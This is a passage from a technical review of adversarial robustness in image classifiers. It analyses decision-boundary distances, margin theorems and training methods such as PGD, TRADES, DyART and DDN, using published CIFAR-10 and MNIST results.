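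Robust accuracy gives the side but not the distance. For that, one can compare ε with the margins of individual images, and Paiton and colleagues give enough detail to do so for two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a limit of 0.5. For their 100 test images, all of which both networks classified correctly, they report accuracies at several L2 distances, which convert into counts of images:

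| Nearest boundary point found within | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 |

On the ordinary network, a perturbation of 0.5 is at least twice as long as needed to reach the decision boundary for 98 of the 100 images. On the adversarially trained network, a perturbation of that size reaches the boundary for only 28 images. For 40 others, the search found no boundary points within a distance of 1. If the search missed none, perturbing those 40 images by up to 0.5, the training limit, still leaves them at least 0.5 from the boundary.

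The boundary is also close in fewer directions after adversarial training. On the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had ten mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary lay within 0.25. On the adversarially trained network, only 7 images had even two perpendicular directions in which it lay within 0.5. A maximum-loss attack can therefore cross the boundary in many directions early in training, but in few later.

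### The boundary around the altered image

The measurements so far start from the clean image. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) started from the adversarial example, so they measured its boundary distance in the strict sense, although only in random directions. From each CIFAR-10 example, they moved along 1,000 random directions and recorded where the predicted label first changed. On MNIST they used 784 directions, moving both forwards and backwards along each. They tested Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, FGSM and their own attack, OptMargin, on networks with ordinary training and with PGD training.

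OptMargin is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed to push examples away from the boundary. It does this by requiring the network to misclassify both the example and 19 copies of it, each shifted a fixed distance in a different direction.

The Carlini-Wagner examples lay close to the boundary in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the original one. OptMargin and FGSM examples had more room around them, though still less than clean images. He et al. show these distances only as curves, but they also ran a numerical test, comparing the network's label for each example with the majority label over 100 random points in a small cube around it (a defence that Cao and Gong had proposed). If a little noise restores the correct label, the misclassified region around the example must be thin in most directions. The table gives undefended networks' accuracy on the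 examples themselves, then under the majority vote.

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% → 99% | 96% → 93% | 65% → 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0% → 95% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% |
| OptMargin | 0% → 1% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 16% |
| FGSM | 9% → 16% | 17% → 16% | 22% → 22% |

Random noise undid most of the Carlini-Wagner examples and almost none of the FGSM ones. This is the clearest direct evidence that minimum-norm and maximum-loss examples lie in different places relative to the boundary, though the samples are small, with 100 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

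OptMargin moved its examples farther from the boundary than Carlini-Wagner did, with little increase in perturbation length. He and colleagues measure length as the root mean square change per pixel value. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the average was 0.82 (out of 255) for Carlini-Wagner, 1.13 for OptMargin and 8 for FGSM. OptMargin's perturbations were 37% longer than Carlini-Wagner's, and they cut accuracy under the vote from 71% to 5%.

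Examples that fail to cross the boundary can still end up near it. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, 94% of the FGSM digits were on the correct side, but the noise vote classified only 54% correctly. Accuracy on clean digits was 100% with or without the noise. FGSM had therefore moved many digits much closer to the boundary without pushing them across.

Distances in random directions overstate the distance to the nearest boundary point, and one can shrink while the other grows. On MNIST, PGD training brought the boundary closer to clean digits in random directions, yet the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation on the same networks grew from 0.073 to 0.088. When searching for the boundary on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues checked the label only every 2 units, more than twice the average length of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, so their curves can't show how far past the boundary the adversarial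 examples were.

Paiton et al. also object that He et al. clipped pixel values to the valid range, which bends the search directions. When Paiton et al. checked this on 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped directions were still perpendicular, so the search did not cover the space evenly. This weakens any claim about the full shape of the region around an example. It matters less for comparing attacks, because He et al. used the same procedure for all of them.

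### Margins over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured perturbation lengths from clean images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images and averaged the lengths in L2 and L∞. Their detailed results cover small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures.

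Mickisch and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the average distance to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch and then fell, even in late epochs, when accuracy hardly changed. They have no firm explanation, but they doubt that overfitting is the cause, since the distance also fell while test error was still improving. They also doubt that the networks were too small, because the same designs behaved differently under adversarial training. When PGD examples replaced half of each batch, the average distance stayed high on Fashion-MNIST, declining slightly, and rose slightly on MNIST. A perturbation of fixed length would therefore push an example further past the boundary late in ordinary training than soon after the first epoch. Adversarial training weakens or reverses this trend.

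Using DeepFool on MNIST, Mickisch and colleagues estimated that the average L2 distance to the decision boundary was nearly twice as large with adversarial training as without. DeepFool may exaggerate that difference. Rony and colleagues, also using MNIST, found that DeepFool's mean perturbation was 2.5 times as long on a PGD-trained network as on an undefended one, but the shortest perturbation from any attack was only 1.2 times as long. The two studies used different networks, so these ratios can't be used directly to correct the first estimate. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their estimates with other attacks.

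They also found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that the boundary keeps moving towards them in both kinds of training. These images need separate treatment when working out where PGD examples go, because they start on the wrong side and raising the loss usually takes them further from the true class. With a linear classifier, a misclassified image would end up past the boundary by its original distance plus ε, instead of the ε minus the margin for a correctly classified image.

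Garaev and colleagues used DeepFool in the same way on CIFAR-10 and got a puzzling result. The ResNet18 with L∞ adversarial training had a mean L∞ distance to the boundary of 0.0139, about 3.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. They point out that this is less than the perturbation limit used in training, although the network had some robustness to PGD. The undefended ResNet18 had a larger mean distance, 0.0227, but almost no robustness.

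The mean margin can be below ε because 43% of the PGD examples were on the wrong side, and many of those images may have had margins far below ε. But if the other 57% had margins of at least ε, the mean would be at least 0.57ε. Garaev and colleagues cite 8/255 as the limit in a widely used adversarial training library, which would make 0.57ε about 0.018, more than they measured. If they used this limit for both training and testing, and averaged over all images, some of the 57% must have had adversarial examples within ε that PGD missed. The mean would also be too low if it left out images on which DeepFool failed, since those are likely to have large margins. Garaev and colleagues conclude that the mismatch casts doubt on the testing method.

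Another figure in the same set, a mean L∞ distance of 0.303 for a larger network (ResNet50) with L∞ adversarial training, is almost certainly too high. Five-step PGD with a limit of 0.25 left only 5.2% of images correctly classified, so at least 94.8% had margins of 0.25 or less. With pixels between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1, so the true mean is at most 0.948 × 0.25 + 0.052 × 1 = 0.289, assuming both measurements used the same pixel scale and comparable images. The mean DeepFool length on these networks is therefore too unreliable to show how far PGD examples overshoot the boundary.

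### Curvature and amount of boundary

Perturbation length minus margin gives a linear estimate of how far an example lies past the boundary. This estimate can be wrong if the boundary is curved, because another part of the boundary may be closer. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network's boundary curved more near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and on average it bent away from the clean image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

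The linear estimate should therefore be more accurate late in adversarial training than early on, but how flat the boundary becomes may depend on the dataset. In the directions where the boundary was closest, Paiton and colleagues found that it curved more for an adversarially trained MNIST network than for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the type of training affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design did.

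In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the volume of the decision boundary within a region, where volume is the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. They sample points, apply FGSM with a small ε, and use the resulting label changes to estimate the size of a thin layer around the boundary, whose size is roughly proportional to the boundary's volume. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with less boundary volume had higher accuracy. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks.

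Boundary volume is not one of the three distances and does not show where any particular adversarial example lies. In the same work, when networks were trained well past their best test loss, points far from the boundary increasingly had gradients that the computer rounded to zero, so FGSM, a gradient attack, could not move them.

### The distance from a PGD example back to the boundary

None of these studies measures how far PGD training examples are from the nearest boundary point, or how that distance changes during training. The studies by Rony, Mickisch, Garaev and Paiton and their colleagues measure distance from the clean image. The study by He and colleagues measures it from the altered image, but only in random directions and not for PGD examples. None of the studies uses the logit margin to measure distance.

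Even training methods that estimate a distance to the boundary at every step measure it from the clean image. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two methods that try to enlarge margins directly. One divides the logit margin by the local slope, and the other, from Xu and colleagues, uses the FAB attack to find a nearby boundary point. Both estimate the clean image's margin, but neither estimates where a PGD example of the same image would lie relative to the boundary.

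Subtracting an attack's estimate of the margin from ε can understate how far an example lies past the boundary, because attacks tend to overestimate margins. For a PGD example that has crossed the boundary, a safer method would be to search the line back to the clean image for the point where the predicted label changes. The distance from that point to the example is an upper bound on the example's distance to the boundary, and a minimum-norm attack started from the example could tighten it. The line search would need only a few extra predictions per image, so researchers could record the bound throughout training.

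## When does training on an adversarial example move the boundary away from the data?

A training step on an adversarial example changes the network's weights to lower the loss at that example. The network becomes more robust at the original image only if the nearest part of the decision boundary moves away from that image. Whether lowering the loss has this effect depends on where the example lies.

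Ding and colleagues worked out this relationship for a single image. Their loss is the negative logit margin, L(δ, θ) = −m(x + δ), so it rises from negative to positive as an example crosses the boundary. The shortest successful perturbation is δ*, and its length d is the margin.

### The gradient of the margin

For a correctly classified image and the L2 norm, the derivation has three steps.

1. As the weights change, δ* moves but stays on the boundary, so L(δ*(θ), θ) = 0 for every θ. Differentiating with respect to θ gives ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ)(∂δ*/∂θ) = 0.
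2. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle. At δ*, the direction in which the perturbation lengthens fastest is therefore also the direction in which the loss rises fastest: ∂‖δ*‖/∂δ = (∂L/∂δ) / ‖∂L/∂δ‖.
3. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin is (∂‖δ*‖/∂δ)(∂δ*/∂θ). Substituting from steps 2 and 1 gives

∇_θ d = −∇_θ L(δ*, θ) / ‖∇_δ L(δ*, θ)‖

The divisor is positive, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and gradient descent on the loss at δ* is gradient ascent on the margin. The constant in Ding and colleagues' proposition lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would mean that lowering the loss shrinks the margin, but the optimality condition in their proof gives the minus sign.

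For the linear classifier from the earlier sections, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 increases the L2 margin at (1, 1) from 0.400 to 0.415. The same change lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point, (0.76, 0.68), by 0.076. Dividing by the slope of 5 gives a predicted margin increase of 0.015, which matches the actual increase. The same calculation gives 0.020 at the clean image, (1, 1), and 0.008 at (0.4, 0.2), where PGD ends with ε = 1.

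### What the derivation assumes

The proposition needs three conditions:

- the shortest successful perturbation is unique;
- the loss and the norm are twice continuously differentiable around δ* and the current weights;
- a matrix made from the second derivatives of the length and the loss, bordered by the loss gradient, has full rank.

The rank condition ensures that the nearest boundary point moves smoothly as the weights change. The condition fails, for example, where the boundary curves around the image as tightly as a circle centred on the image would. A tiny change in the weights could then move the nearest point far along the boundary.

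It matters that the nearest boundary point is unique, because the margin is the distance to the closest part of the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies 0.40 from a data point on both the left and the right. An update that lowers the loss at the right-hand boundary point might move that side to 0.45 and the left side to 0.38, which would shrink the margin from 0.40 to 0.38. Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but with a near tie, a slightly larger step can shrink the margin in the same way.

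Near ties for the closest boundary point may be common. Paiton and colleagues found boundary points at similar distances in many perpendicular directions, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the random directions they sampled in between. In most cases, adversarial training also increased the number of wrong classes around an image, so the closest point may jump from one class's boundary to another's. Xu and colleagues warn of such jumps and note that a piece of boundary can also disappear during training, in which case its speed typically goes to infinity.

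Smoothness does not hold for most adversarially trained networks. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, the L∞ norm has kinks too, and the logit margin has one wherever the two highest-scoring wrong classes tie. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result for ReLU networks. If δ* is unique and the current weights are not a local minimum of the loss at δ*, then some direction in weight space lowers that loss, and a suitable step in that direction increases the margin.

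The proof considers every perturbation no longer than the current margin. The highest loss among them is zero, at δ*. A version of Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of a maximum, shows that this highest loss falls at the same rate as the loss at δ*. Once it is below zero, the model classifies the image correctly under all of these perturbations, so the margin has grown. Unlike the proof for the smooth case, this one gives no formula for how much it grows.

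Xu and colleagues derived a formula that also covers L∞, with the slope measured in the dual norm. They assume that the logit margin is differentiable once at the boundary point, and that this point moves differentiably as the weights change. The point only has to be the nearest in its own neighbourhood, in which case the formula describes how that piece of the boundary moves. This makes the formula usable with real attacks, since they can rarely be guaranteed to find the nearest point overall.

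In practice, training uses cross-entropy instead of the logit margin. Ding and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient of a "soft" logit margin loss, which replaces the highest wrong score with a smoothed maximum over all the wrong classes. The soft boundary lies where the true class has probability one half, so no other class can be ahead there. With ten classes, the actual logit margin there is between 0 and log 9, about 2.2. An attack that stops at the soft boundary may therefore fall slightly short of the real boundary.

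### Training at a fixed perturbation limit

Standard adversarial training lowers the highest loss within ε, whichever side of the boundary that point is on. Let ρ be the highest loss within ε before an update. Ding and colleagues prove that, for the logit margin loss, if the update lowers this highest loss, the shortest perturbation that reaches a loss of ρ cannot get shorter. When ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and this perturbation is δ*, the shortest one that reaches the boundary, so the margin grows. Otherwise, the perturbation's length is only a lower bound on the margin if ε is smaller than the margin, and only an upper bound if ε is larger.

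A one-dimensional example shows how much weaker the bounds are. Let the loss at distance t from the image be t − 0.4, so the margin is 0.4. Each row of the table is a separate update from this starting point, and each lowers the highest loss within its ε.

| ε | Loss after the update | Highest loss within ε | Distance at which the loss reaches ρ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5t − 0.25 | 0 → −0.05 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
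| 0.2 | 2t − 0.7 | −0.2 → −0.3 | 0.2 → 0.25 | 0.4 → 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5t − 0.15 | 0.6 → 0.35 | 1 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.3 |

With ε = 1, the update lowers the loss at the training example from 0.6 to 0.35, but it also moves the boundary closer to the image, from 0.4 to 0.3. Training at t = 0.4 could not have produced this update, because the update raises the loss there from 0 to 0.05. If an update makes the loss negative at 0.4 and the loss still increases with t, then the loss is also negative everywhere closer to the image, so the boundary moves beyond 0.4.

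The margin also shrinks with ε = 0.2, even though a lower bound on it grows. The theorem guarantees that the margin stays above ε in this case, but there is no such lower bound with ε = 1.

A straight-line loss with slope s and margin d has the value s(ε − d) at distance ε. Past the boundary (ε > d), an update can lower this value by reducing the slope, even if the margin shrinks a little. Short of the boundary (ε < d), an update can lower it by increasing the slope. The loss depends on the slope except at ε = d, where only a change in the margin can change it. The same formula holds for a linear classifier with any number of inputs, where s is the norm of the weight vector. For example, changing 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 to 2.9x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.95 lowers the highest loss within an L2 distance of 1 from the point (1, 1) from 3.00 to 2.99, but it also reduces the margin at that point from 0.400 to 0.395.

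The theorem allows training past the boundary to either shrink or widen the margin, and Ding and colleagues draw one case of each. It does not show that margins usually shrink, and it describes only a single update. If training eventually brings the highest loss within distance ε of an image below zero, that image's margin exceeds ε, even if earlier updates shrank it. The theorem therefore matters most for images on which training never achieves this.

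Ding and colleagues predicted from the theorem that training with a large ε should go better if ε starts small and grows, because early updates would then raise a lower bound on the margin. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations. At ε = 24/255, training with the full ε from the start gave 10.9% clean accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while increasing ε linearly from zero over 50 epochs gave 58.4%. At the more usual 8/255, the gradual increase made almost no difference, with robust accuracy at that ε of 46.2% with it and 46.5% without. The result at 24/255 agrees with the prediction, but the theorem does not explain why a network should collapse to guessing.

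### Margins during L2 training on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues checked this more directly by tracking the margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. After every epoch, they estimated each image's L2 margin as the length of a 1,000-step DDN perturbation. They compared PGD training at ε = 2.5 with their own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which trains on an estimate of each image's nearest boundary point. For this comparison, they set MMA to target margins of up to 3.0.

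Most margins were near zero at the start, and both methods increased them on average. Under PGD training, some margins grew past 2.5 while others stayed near zero. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under PGD, compared with 20.4% under MMA. With 500 images, this gap is too large to be sampling noise. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training enlarges the margins of easy images and leaves those of hard images small.

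The theorem would lead us to expect that pattern, but two features of the experiment weaken the link. Ding and colleagues define the margin of a misclassified image as zero, so the shares below 0.05 should include any training images that the networks misclassified. MMA training also computes part of its loss on clean images, which by itself should reduce these errors. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the adversarial examples' position from the effect of the amount of clean training.

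The limit of 2.5 was also far larger than most margins at the start of training, so the experiment largely tests PGD training in cases where the theorem gives it the least support. With a smaller limit, fewer images would have margins below the limit.

### Clean errors and boundary errors

The margin theory treats an image as better protected whenever its margin grows. Robust accuracy is cruder, since it only counts whether the margin exceeds ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the resulting error into two parts:

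robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. The two add up to the robust error, because every input that is not robust belongs to exactly one of these groups. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

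Moving the boundary away from correctly classified inputs reduces the boundary error but may increase the natural error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label changes after every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a label change, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

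The TRADES training method gives each part of the error its own term. One term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The other penalises the largest difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on any altered image within ε. This penalty does not use the true label, so it pushes the boundary away even from images the network gets wrong. The weight 1/λ sets the strength of the penalty.

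Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and measured its accuracy on clean images and under twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031. Their results give the following values for the two kinds of error, where the boundary error is again a lower bound.

| Weight on the penalty (1/λ) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
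| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Going from 0.1 to 5 more than halved the boundary error and more than doubled the natural error. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 percentage points over the same range, so how much clean accuracy falls depends on the task.

The boundary error and the average margin can move in different directions. In the one-dimensional example, the update shrank the margin from 0.4 to 0.3. At a test limit of 1, the image counts towards the boundary error both before and after the update, so the boundary error doesn't change. At a test limit of 0.35, the image is robust before the update and counts as an error after it.

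### One network, many images

The margin theorems concern one image and one update, but a network uses the same weights for every image. We can see the effect by adding a second training point, at (0.5, 0.5) and from the other class, to the earlier linear classifier example. The L2 margins are 0.40 for (1, 1) and 0.30 for the new point. Raising the constant from −5 to −4.9 lowers the loss at the boundary point nearest to (1, 1). This increases the margin of (1, 1) to 0.42, as the theorems imply, but reduces the new point's margin to 0.28.

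This conflict is unavoidable when two points with opposite labels lie less than 2ε apart. Their L2 margins cannot add up to more than the distance between them, so at least one margin must be below ε. The conflict need not arise for points further apart, but it may if the network cannot reshape one part of its boundary without shifting another.

*DAFA* (2024) describes a conflict of this kind between whole classes. It shows that, in a simplified two-class problem, adversarial training with a larger ε for one class leaves the boundary nearer the centre of the other, which protects the first class more but makes the second less robust.

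The formula from Xu and colleagues makes the effect of sharing explicit. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin changes during training, so a negative speed means that the boundary is approaching. If x̂ᵢ is the boundary point nearest to image i, and x′ⱼ is the example used to train on image j, then under gradient descent the speed for image i is proportional to

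Σⱼ ∇_θ L(x̂ᵢ) · ∇_θ ℓ(x′ⱼ)

where ℓ is the training loss and the sum runs over the batch. The term for j = i is the image's own contribution. If x′ᵢ lies at x̂ᵢ and ℓ is the logit margin loss, this term is a squared length and cannot be negative. If x′ᵢ lies elsewhere, it can have either sign, as in the one-dimensional example. All the other terms can have either sign wherever their examples lie. In a batch of 256 images there are 255 of them for every one that the placement of x′ᵢ can control.

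Xu and colleagues measured these speeds on CIFAR-10 for a single step of PGD training with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They started from two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. One was trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The other was trained adversarially and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation because batch normalisation gives a network different boundaries in training and in testing. They used the FAB attack to find the nearest boundary points.

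Among the correctly classified images in the batch used to compute a training step, those with margins below 8/255 most needed protection. The step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of them on the first network and 29.4% on the second, and away from the rest. A margin that shrinks in one step can recover in later ones.

The measurement does not show whether an image's margin shrank because its own PGD example was in the wrong place or because other images outweighed it. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the gradients from clean and adversarial examples also conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In its synthetic experiment, clean and robust accuracy both fell as the perturbation limit and the conflict between the gradients grew. Larger limits also make the task harder in other ways, so the conflict may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

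The margin-tracking and speed experiments also measure only training images, and improvements on these may not carry over to new images. *On robust overfitting* (2023) found that the perturbations around neighbouring points spread over a wider range of directions as PGD training continues. It conjectured that the boundary becomes smooth early in training, then more complicated as the network memorises its perturbed training images. A boundary that bends around individual training images could increase their margins while barely increasing those of test images.

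### Training on the margin directly

Xu and colleagues designed a method called DyART (dynamics-aware robust training) to reduce the conflict. It begins with ten epochs of ordinary training, because the margin is defined only for images that the network classifies correctly. After that, its loss combines cross-entropy on clean images with a cost for each small margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R is below a threshold r₀, and 0 otherwise

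The gradient of this cost function comes from the margin formula, so DyART, like MMA, trains on boundary points. To save computation, it uses a soft boundary, which is never further from the image than the real one. DyART also keeps the formula's division by the slope, which MMA omits. For a single image, the slope affects only the step size, but in a batch it also influences which images' margins grow when their updates conflict.

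The cost is convex so that smaller margins receive more weight. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, this effect is slight, because the weight on a margin R is exp(−3R), which falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold r₀. The threshold excludes images with larger margins altogether, so it probably does more than the convexity to focus training on vulnerable images.

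Xu and colleagues compared one step of DyART with one step of PGD training on the same batch and the same normally trained network. Among images with margins below 4/255, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% under DyART and 29.2% under PGD training. Training at the boundary, together with DyART's other changes, roughly halved the share of images whose margins shrank. The remaining cases fit the argument about shared weights, since a correct gradient for each image does not ensure that every margin grows when training adds the gradients together.

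The gains in accuracy after full training were smaller. Xu and colleagues tested the finished networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with L∞ limits on the perturbations.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
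| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART was 1.5 percentage points better than PGD training at nearly the same clean accuracy. It was only 0.4 points better than TRADES, which does not train on boundary points, but TRADES had lower clean accuracy. At 16/255, TRADES was ahead. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes, DyART reached 18.0% at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for PGD training, and also had higher clean accuracy.

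DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose by nine points, to 63.89%, when Xu and colleagues added 10 million images from a generative model to the training data. That increase is several times DyART's gain over PGD training. When Brooks and colleagues later compared DyART's components, they left out the generated images and weight averaging so that neither would obscure the effect of the loss function.

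The smaller gain in the table cannot be attributed to placement alone either, because DyART also adds a clean loss, a threshold and a different weighting of images. MMA training also uses examples near the boundary, but it reached 44.02% at 8/255 in the same comparison, nine points below PGD training.

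## Does training on examples that only just cross the boundary make a model robust?

The margin formula favours training examples at the nearest boundary point. DyART and MMA training use such examples, but they also change the loss in other ways. A simpler approach is to run a minimum-norm attack on each training image and train on the result. Researchers have tried versions of this since they first described adversarial examples.

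### Retraining on stored examples

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on the original digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples generated with L-BFGS. They kept replacing random parts of the pool with new examples generated against the current network. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout (two standard ways to reduce overfitting). They measured these errors on unaltered digits, so the experiment shows that clean accuracy improved but not whether robustness did.

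The network also improved only when Szegedy and colleagues adversarially altered the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them. Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than altered images. A small change to a hidden layer's output may not correspond to any small change to the image, so this result is weak evidence about where an altered image should lie relative to the decision boundary.

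Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that adding adversarial examples to the training data significantly increased robustness. They measured robustness by the average length of DeepFool's own perturbations, which is risky for a retrained network because DeepFool can greatly overestimate that network's margins.

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, argued that the smallest perturbations are not the best for training. Their attack uses the network's gradients to choose a direction, then searches along it for the first point where the label changes. For each digit they used up to nine directions, one towards each wrong class. They then lengthened the perturbations by 5%. In the linear example from the earlier sections, this would increase the perturbation from 0.40 to 0.42 and leave the example 0.02 past the boundary.

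They started with three copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and fine-tuned each copy three times on each kind of image. The table gives average error rates on the ordinary MNIST test set and on 70,000 stored adversarial images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean error | Error on stored adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.21% |
| One million randomly distorted digits | 0.70% | 48.35% |
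| FGSM direction, first label change | 0.79% | 31.06% |
| Five directions, first label change | 0.72% | 21.52% |
| Nine directions, first label change | 0.68% | 21.10% |
| Nine directions, stretched by 5% | 0.67% | 14.85% |

Both nine-direction sets contained about 340,000 images, so the number of images does not explain the drop from 21.10% to 14.85%. Going from five directions to nine made almost no difference. The clean errors in the last two rows are too close to tell apart, given the variation between training runs.

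Rozsa and colleagues made the 70,000 test images in advance by attacking the original networks, not the fine-tuned ones. A network classifies an image just past the old boundary correctly as soon as fine-tuning moves that part of the boundary a little, but a new attack might still find an equally short perturbation in another direction. Fine-tuning on random distortions alone cut the error from 64% to 48%, so a network can improve this much on the test without training on any attack.

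The test set also slightly favoured stretching. A seventh of its images (two of the 14 types) were stretched by 5% or 10%. The error on these images would have had to fall by about 44 percentage points to account for the whole improvement, so some other types probably improved too.

Stretching may have helped because the training images were fixed. As the boundary moves during fine-tuning, an image that started exactly on it soon ends up on the correct side and has less effect on training. A stretched image stays on the wrong side a little longer. An attack that recomputes its examples at every step avoids this problem, so a 5% stretch may not help in adversarial training.

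Rozsa and colleagues also grouped their training images by a score for visual similarity to the original. Training on images with intermediate scores gave better results than training on the most or least similar ones. The score depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size, so this result does not identify the best distance past the boundary.

### How DDN training differs from PGD training

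Rony and colleagues recompute minimum-norm examples for every training batch by running 100 iterations of DDN, and shorten any perturbation longer than the limit ε to exactly ε. They train only on the altered images, aiming to push the boundary away from the original images at each step. They note that the method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training, but argue that PGD only approximates the highest loss in practice, so the two methods should be compared by experiment.

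For a linear classifier and an L2 limit, the two methods compare as follows.

| Training image | DDN example | PGD example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, margin below ε | Just past the boundary | At the limit, past the boundary |
| Correctly classified, margin above ε | At the limit, short of the boundary | At the same point |
| Misclassified | Almost at the original image | At the limit, further from the true class's region |

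The last row follows from DDN's rule for changing the radius. If the model already misclassifies an image, the radius shrinks by 5% at every iteration, from 1 to about 0.006 after 100 iterations. PGD makes such an image harder to classify, but DDN training treats it almost as ordinary training would, which may help clean accuracy.

On a deep network, the DDN and PGD examples can also differ when the margin exceeds ε. DDN searches for a boundary point outside the limit and then moves back towards the original image, while PGD searches for the highest loss inside the limit. If the boundary curves, the two methods may end at different points. Both points still fall short of the boundary, so their positions relative to it differ mainly for images whose margin is below ε.

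The loss also gives the examples different weights. With two classes and cross-entropy, an example's weight, meaning the size of the loss gradient with respect to its logit margin, equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. This probability is 0.5 on the boundary. In the linear example with ε = 1, PGD reaches a logit margin of −3, where the probability is 0.95. A PGD example far past the boundary can therefore have almost twice the weight of a DDN example.

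The number of images this affects changes during training. Rony and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for 30 more, with an L2 limit of 1. An undefended network of the same design had only 0.1% accuracy at half that distance, so at first nearly every DDN example could reach the boundary. The finished network classified 89.0% of test images correctly when they were unaltered, and 39.9% withstood every attack within a distance of 1. The other 49% were classified correctly until attacked, and for these DDN could still stop at the boundary while PGD would continue past it.

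On MNIST, the methods became more alike. Training limited perturbations to 2.4, but the median shortest perturbation that attacks found on the finished network was 2.55. For more than half of the test digits, a DDN example within the training limit would thus fall short of the boundary, so by the end of training the method was no longer using examples that only just cross the boundary for most digits.

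### Results of DDN training

Rony and colleagues tested the networks with the Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN attacks, and counted an image as robust if the shortest successful perturbation was longer than the test limit. They compared their networks with undefended ones and with the public networks of Mądry and colleagues. All lengths are L2 norms.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at lower limit | Robust accuracy at higher limit | Mean shortest perturbation |
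|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1.5 and 2.0), undefended | 99.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% | 1.38 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5% | 67.3% | 38.6% | 1.69 |
| MNIST, DDN | 99.0% | 87.2% | 74.8% | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.5 and 1.0), undefended | not given | 0.1% | 0% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% | 0.86 |

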